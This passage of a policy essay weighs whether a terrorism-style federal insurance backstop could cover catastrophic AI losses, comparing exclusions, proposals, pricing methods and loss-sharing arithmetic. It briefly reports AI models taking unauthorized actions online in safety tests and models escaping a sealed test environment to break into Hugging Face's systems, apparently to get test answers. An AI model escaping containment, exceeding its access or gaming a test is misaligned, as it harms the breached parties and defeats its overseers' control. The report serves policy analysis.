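The rules for sharing losses were easy to copy. The pandemic bill and FDD's cyber proposal both include deductibles, co-payments and caps, which can work without a reliable estimate of how often disasters will happen. Existing insurers could also sell the policies and handle the claims, although adjusting millions of pandemic claims at once would have been much harder than adjusting claims from one city.

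The finding of terrorism didn't work well for cyberattacks, because the government may not know who was responsible, and the most damaging attackers may want money or be fighting someone else. A public health emergency doesn't depend on anyone's motive, so for pandemics the greater problem is recovering the money. A cyberattack would leave more businesses unharmed to share the cost than a pandemic would, but FDD would collect only from those that buy cyber insurance.

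Neither FDD's cyber proposal nor Maloney's pandemic proposal kept the terrorism program's requirement that every insurer offer the cover. FDD had less need for it because companies can already buy cyber insurance. Omitting it was a serious flaw in the pandemic proposal, since insurers had already excluded the risk and could have declined to join.

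## Could a similar program cover catastrophic AI losses?

Insurers have started to exclude artificial intelligence from coverage without a catastrophe like the one that led them to exclude terrorism. Researchers and industry groups have responded by proposing federal guarantees, some modeled partly on the terrorism program. Copying that program's formulas would work badly, mainly because companies create AI risk themselves and insurers collect very little premium for it.

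### Exclusions and specialist cover

The Insurance Services Office, which drafted the terrorism exclusions of 2001, introduced exclusions for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) in January 2026. Insurers can add them to general liability policies, which pay when a business harms other people. According to the law firm Fenwick, they remove cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI. More than 60 insurers filed AI exclusions in 2026, and by April state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of requests from large insurers' subsidiaries, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed AI auditors, funded the study.

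Insurers don't have to use an approved exclusion, and AIG has said it has no current plans to. But some exclusions are very broad. W.R. Berkley's applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover because the person suing it alleged AI use in the complaint.

Most existing policies don't mention AI, so insurers may be covering it without charging for it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) estimates that this "silent" cover accounts for more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents, which take actions such as moving money with little human oversight. The paper's lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance. Silent cover resembles the terrorism cover that insurers gave away before September 2001, but businesses can't be sure a court will agree that their policies cover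 AI. In February 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers did not have to defend it against thousands of claims about social media addiction.

A few specialists sell policies that explicitly cover AI risks. AIUC offers up to $50 million of cover per customer and Armilla up to $25 million. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold a guarantee that pays if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Where insurers had taken a visible position on a threat, they advertised cover for it in 53 percent of cases, excluded it in 20 percent and left it unclear in the rest. The 53 percent is an upper limit because it is based on marketing rather than contracts. Leung and colleagues found no publicly visible product that covers the combined losses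 when one AI provider's failure affects the customers of many insurers.

The largest AI developers mostly bear their own risk. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for AI risks. Anthropic is reportedly using some of its own funds to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026). Both companies have reportedly considered setting up captive insurers. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Investigating an insurance for AI startup* argues that such companies are poor customers for insurers because they are big enough to manage without insurance and know far more about their systems than an insurer does. The companies with the most control over the danger may therefore pay little in premiums.

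### How close is the parallel with 2002?

Under the terrorism exclusion of 2002, insurers still covered attacks that did less than $25 million of damage. The new AI exclusions have no such threshold. A shortage of capital can't explain why they also exclude claims too small to threaten any insurer's solvency.

Poor information is a better explanation. CSIS notes that false output from AI systems has led to losses or claims ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for an airline chatbot's invented refund policy, to $110 million, for alleged defamation by Google's search summaries. An insurer can't base its prices on the average claim without knowing roughly how much that is. Insurers also seldom know how their customers use AI. In a 2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, they mostly based their answers on opinion, because they collect little data on AI use when they sell a policy.

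There is less evidence of economic harm than there was in 2002. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept operating with cover worth far less than the claims against them, although CSIS argues that for many businesses an uninsurable activity is effectively prohibited. According to Trout and colleagues, businesses' spending on frontier AI grew by more than 300 percent in 2025. That was before most of the exclusions could take effect, so it doesn't show that businesses will ignore them. No one has yet identified a case like that of the New York contractor who could not borrow to build an apartment tower.

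In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026) make the strongest case against intervening. They predict that fears about insuring AI liability will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted." Existing policies already cover much of this liability, and Abraham and Sharkey expect specialist cover to grow as cyber insurance did. They put the US cyber market at $16.6 billion, while the Foundation for Defense of Democracies puts it at $9.1 billion for 2024, but by either figure it grew from almost nothing. They also want courts to consider each kind of liability separately, because injuries or property damage may still be insurable when another kind of liability is hard to insure.

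This argument is convincing for ordinary claims but less so for catastrophes, because the cyber market grew large without working out how to insure them. Cyber insurers have narrowed their cover for state-backed attacks, and a single worm could still cost them many years of premiums.

CSIS replies that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and that better data would help AI insurance mature faster. It adds that a federal backstop would cost nothing if the optimists were right, because it would never pay out. But like the terrorism guarantee, the backstop would expose taxpayers to risk even in years when it paid nothing.

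### Four proposals

The plans for government help differ in who pays before the government does.

| Plan | Pays first | Pays next | Government's part | When the government pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI* | Developers' compulsory liability insurance | Industry pool, for recurring smaller losses | Reinsurance | After rare, extreme losses |
| Trout and colleagues | Private insurers | Insurer owned by AI developers, and catastrophe bonds | Covers the excess | When losses exceed private capacity |
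| CSIS | Insurers and developers | Industry-funded pool | Covers losses above the industry's capital | After a certified AI failure with losses above a set total |
| Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* | Developers, through fees in advance | No separate layer | Indemnifies developers directly | After a disaster that private insurers can't cover |

Stetler draws on precedents including nuclear, terrorism, crop and flood insurance. Requiring developers to buy insurance would prevent the riskiest ones from going without it. The industry pool is harder to justify because it would cover recurring, moderate losses, the kind ordinary insurers handle best. If the pool charged all developers the same, careful ones would subsidize careless ones.

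Trout and colleagues think private capital could absorb catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars, though with difficulty. Much of the capacity would come from a mutual, a nonprofit insurer owned by its customers, in which AI developers would insure one another. It would be modeled on a mutual that insures nuclear plant owners and helps police their safety. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) suggests that if developers don't form a mutual, the government could make insurance compulsory and require insurers to provide it through a joint company.

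The government could demand security measures, transparency and premiums in return for its guarantee. It could also give insurers summary results from classified tests of AI models, which no private company could produce. Trout and colleagues prefer this arrangement to the terrorism program, which they call "a straight subsidy." That description overlooks the surcharges that would repay the Treasury after all but the largest attacks.

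CSIS proposes building the guarantee in stages. A federal agency would first collect reports of AI incidents, and regulators would map which losses insurers exclude. Congress would then set the size of the guarantee, which would be layered like nuclear insurance. CSIS credits Trout and colleagues with a plan for about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. But in their report, the $500 million is the first layer of nuclear insurance, followed by an industry layer of about $13 billion. They describe the proportions of their own AI plan as illustrative.

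### Setting a price by survey

Trout's 2024 plan is the only one of the four with a detailed method for pricing the government's promise. Developers would have to pay a fee for each training run above a certain amount of computing power. The fee would rise with the computing power used and with experts' estimates of the danger.

The experts would include the developers, who know the most but also want low fees. Trout would therefore use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays people for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. For each answer, the main part of the score is:

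ln(actual share ÷ predicted share)

Suppose experts must choose between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100 chance of some disaster, and on average they predict that 10 percent of the group will choose 1 in 100. If 25 percent do, that answer scores ln(0.25 ÷ 0.10), or about 0.92. The other answer scores ln(0.75 ÷ 0.90), or about −0.18. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the risk is higher will expect that answer to be more common than the rest of the group predicts, so giving it honestly seems likely to score highest.

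This works only if most of the other respondents are honest too. Trout would make independent experts the large majority and could leave out a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. Even then, the method rewards honesty rather than accuracy, so if all the experts share a mistaken belief, they can answer honestly and still set the wrong price. Terrorism modelers who rely on expert panels have the same problem.

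Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research, with a matching formula that favors projects several developers support. If contributors give c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ, the project receives:

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, the government would add $12 million, for a total of $16 million. If one developer gave $4 million alone, the government would add nothing. The formula favors research that many companies find useful but each would rather let a competitor fund.

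The plan would either expire on a set date or gradually transfer risk to developers. Trout cites the terrorism and nuclear programs as precedents, but Congress has repeatedly extended both.

### Developers control much of the danger

A guarantee without an advance charge is riskier for AI than for terrorism, because it would protect the companies that create the danger. An AI developer decides what to train, how thoroughly to test it and whether to release it, while the owner of an office tower can install barriers but can't stop terrorists from wanting to attack.

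AI developers already have too little financial reason to prevent the largest disasters, because they can't lose more than they are worth. Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion, and its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $100 million. It has no financial reason to spend $500 million a year on a precaution that would remove the danger, even though doing so would prevent $1 billion a year in expected damage. If it had to pay a yearly charge of $1 billion that fell as the risk fell, the precaution would save it money.

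Trout adds that developers are racing for a very large market, and that any safety research one developer pays for also benefits its competitors. An insurer with its own money at stake could partly counteract these incentives to neglect safety by inspecting developers and charging careless ones more.

AI systems are also easier to test than terrorists' intentions. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorized action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety tests, according to CSIS. An insurer could run such tests before selling a policy and repeat them after each update. The results wouldn't show how often the same behavior would occur in ordinary use or what it would cost, so they couldn't serve as a loss record.

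Trout is optimistic that insurers can price rare disasters if they study them closely. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers had estimated one serious incident every 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be roughly right, while a government report had estimated one every 20,000. But a reactor changes slowly over its lifetime, whereas the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months, according to Trout and colleagues. Last year's test results may therefore be a poor guide to this year's models. Insurers may also lack access to the most dangerous models, because developers restrict who can use them.

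Developers don't fully control how their models are used. Criminals can misuse a well-tested model, and businesses can install it carelessly. If terrorists used AI to carry out an attack, the existing program could cover the damage, since the Act's definition of terrorism doesn't depend on the tools they use.

### Who would be liable?

The terrorism program mainly helps businesses that have suffered an attack. Much AI insurance would instead protect businesses against lawsuits by people they have harmed. Insurers find lawsuits hard to predict even after a terrorist attack.

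Contracts make this more complicated. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, and other providers have similar terms. Suppose a hospital pays $200,000 a year for a model that gives dangerous advice, and patients win $50 million. The hospital could recover at most $200,000 from the developer. Its own insurer would pay most of the rest, if the policy covered AI at all. A federal program that dealt only with developers' insurance would miss this loss. (Several large providers do protect their customers against copyright claims.)

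Timing would be another problem. The terrorism program adds up losses by calendar year, which works because an explosion happens on a known date. A biased hiring model might reject applicants for three years before anyone sued. Congress would have to decide whether to count those losses in the year the model was released, the years it rejected applicants, or the year of the lawsuits. That choice could determine whether the losses reached a trigger or exceeded a cap.

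Court rulings can also make losses correlated. If an appeals court held that companies were responsible for everything their AI agents did, the expected cost of thousands of policies would rise on the same day, without any change in the technology.

Congress could reduce this uncertainty by making developers strictly liable for certain catastrophes, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Trout and colleagues suggest combining this with exclusive liability, under which victims could sue only the developer, as in nuclear law. Insurers could then focus on preventing accidents instead of arguing about blame.

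Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability for businesses in general would duplicate insurance and raise its total cost. The people strict liability was meant to protect could end up worse off if the gain in safety were smaller than the added cost. This objection has less force if strict liability applies only to rare catastrophes. Even strict liability would not help with harms that are spread thinly over many people or that nobody can trace to a particular system. Trout identifies this as a general limit of using insurance to control risk.

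### A few companies behind thousands of claims

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google provide the models behind more than 80 percent of business uses of AI, according to Trout and colleagues. A flaw in one widely used model could therefore lead to claims from customers in every industry and region at once.

A terrorism insurer limits how much property it covers within any small area, and it can spread its coverage across hundreds of city blocks. An AI insurer could set a similar limit for each model provider, but it would soon reach the limit for every provider. If the limit were $300 million each and customers were spread evenly among three providers, it could sell only $900 million of cover.

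Trout and colleagues argue that one failure might not affect everyone, because each provider offers several models with different weaknesses and because most companies that build products on these models keep a competitor's model ready as a replacement. A replacement helps after an outage but doesn't undo harm from months of subtly wrong answers, and some attacks may work on every provider's models.

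Leung and colleagues conclude that failures shared across a provider's customers violate two basic conditions of insurance, because the losses are not independent and their size has no clear limit. An insurer that charged enough to cover the worst case would find no buyers. Catastrophe bonds could help, but investors would need a measurable event to trigger payment, and an outage or a model's withdrawal might not correspond closely to insured losses.

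With so few AI developers, it would be easy to know whom to bill after a disaster, as with nuclear reactors, but each bill would be much larger. If five developers shared the roughly $15 billion that reactor owners could owe after an accident, each would pay $3 billion, compared with $158 million per reactor. If the disaster bankrupted the developer that caused it, the other four would owe $3.75 billion each, perhaps while investors were abandoning the industry. Collecting some of the money beforehand would reduce the risk that they couldn't pay.

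### Twenty years of premium in one loss

The terrorism program's formula for sharing losses depends on insurers having a large and varied business. Suppose a new program copied the terrorism program's terms but covered only specialist AI policies. Insurers have sold $50 million of cover to each of 200 companies for $500,000 a year, so premiums total $100 million a year. All 200 companies use the same AI model, and a flaw in it causes each to claim in full, for an insured loss of $10 billion.

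If insurers collect $100 million a year in premiums and face a $10 billion loss, their combined deductible is 20 percent of premiums, or $20 million. They also owe 20 percent of the remaining $9.98 billion, or $1.996 billion. In total they pay $2.016 billion, about 20 years of premiums, and the government pays $7.984 billion. Specialist insurers would probably go bankrupt even with this support.

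The table compares this with the same loss under the terrorism program, if it fell on all insurers in proportion to their premiums.

| | Specialist AI policies only | All lines in the terrorism program |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly premium | $100 million | $327 billion |
| Combined deductibles | $20 million | $65.4 billion |
| Insurers pay | $2.016 billion | $10 billion |
| Insurers' payment as a share of yearly premium | 2,016% | 3% |
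| Government pays | $7.984 billion | Nothing |

A lower deductible would hardly help the specialists, because 99 percent of what they owe is co-payment. Congress would have to cut the co-payment from 20 percent to about 0.8 percent to limit their total bill to one year's premium. The government would then pay $9.9 billion of the $10 billion, and insurers would have very little reason to care how large the loss became.

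Counting all of an insurer's commercial premium would solve the problem for large insurers that sell many kinds of coverage, but not for specialists or captives. An AI developer's captive, like the captives that insure single buildings against terrorism, could collect a small premium and leave the government to pay nearly 80 percent of a huge claim.

A deductible based on how much the insurer could lose would work better. It might be a fixed sum, as in nuclear insurance, or a percentage of the coverage the insurer has sold. In the example, a deductible of 5 percent of the $10 billion of coverage would be $500 million instead of $20 million. Regulators could require insurers to hold that much capital before selling the policies, and the government could pay all losses above that amount. Investors who wanted a 10 percent annual return on the $500 million would need $50 million a year, half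 of the present premium, so the policies would cost much more.

To recover its money, the government would also have to surcharge more than AI premiums. A 3 percent surcharge on $100 million in annual AI premiums would raise $3 million a year, so repaying $7.984 billion would take about 2,700 years. The same surcharge on all premiums in the terrorism program would raise the money in less than a year. But policyholders such as florists and warehouse owners would then pay for an AI developer's mistake, which is harder to defend than asking them to share the cost of an attack on the country.

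Charging developers would be fairer. If a loss like this happened once a century, the government's expected cost would be about $80 million a year. That would use up most of the premium on the specialist policies, but it would be a small expense for companies that can agree to a $1.5 billion settlement. As with terrorism, nobody knows whether once a century is the right estimate.

### Losses that nobody could pay

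A $100 billion cap like the terrorism program's would cover only a small part of the losses from some hypothetical AI disasters. Trout and colleagues put the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 in the United States at more than $10 trillion. If terrorists used AI to cause a pandemic on that scale, a program with that cap would cover less than 1 percent of the losses.

Some experts also fear that people could lose control of advanced AI systems, which could cause human extinction. No guarantee could compensate anyone for that. For risks this large, the fees in Trout's 2024 plan would work more like a tax on risk than like insurance premiums. They would still have a purpose, because developers would pay them before a disaster and could lower them by making their systems safer.

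### What would count as an AI catastrophe?

The terrorism program would exclude most AI accidents, because it covers only acts by people who intended to coerce the public or the government. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of some of its models when they escaped from a sealed environment. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. Even if the break-in had caused billions of dollars in damage, the Treasury Secretary could hardly have certified it as terrorism.

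CSIS wants Congress to decide before any disaster occurs what kind of AI failure would qualify, how large the total loss must be and which official would certify the event. As a warning, it cites the drug company Merck's dispute with its insurers over about $1.4 billion of cover for the NotPetya cyberattack. They settled only in January 2024, more than six years after the attack.

An AI program would need a finding about cause rather than motive. If a bank's employee approves a bad loan on an AI system's advice, the loss might be due to the model, the bank's software or the employee. As with cyberattacks, someone would also have to decide which claims count as one event. Ten thousand wrong diagnoses from one flawed model might reach the trigger only if counted together.

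### Before or after the first disaster?

Trout and colleagues want governments and insurers to prepare now. They warn that a disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the US economy several trillion dollars if insurers suddenly withdrew and businesses stopped using AI. That estimate is speculative, and their comparison with 2001 makes the insurance crisis that year look more damaging than lending data from 2002 suggest. But if Congress wrote a plan in the weeks after a catastrophe, it would probably require little of the companies it rescued.

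CSIS warns that Congress would be acting "in the dark" if it approved a backstop before any loss data existed. Congress approved the terrorism backstop without such data in 2002, but it could rely on a large base of commercial premiums for the deductibles and surcharges. An AI program would have no such base unless Congress charged developers or all commercial policyholders.

Leung and colleagues expect a government backstop to be the last of six possible arrangements to appear, because no large AI loss has yet created pressure for one. They think insurers will first limit or exclude losses from a single provider's failure. In the meantime, Congress could decide who would certify a disaster and how developers would repay the government, without yet promising any money. Rules alone would give insurers little confidence, but taxpayers would not have to provide a guarantee before anyone had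 agreed to pay for it.
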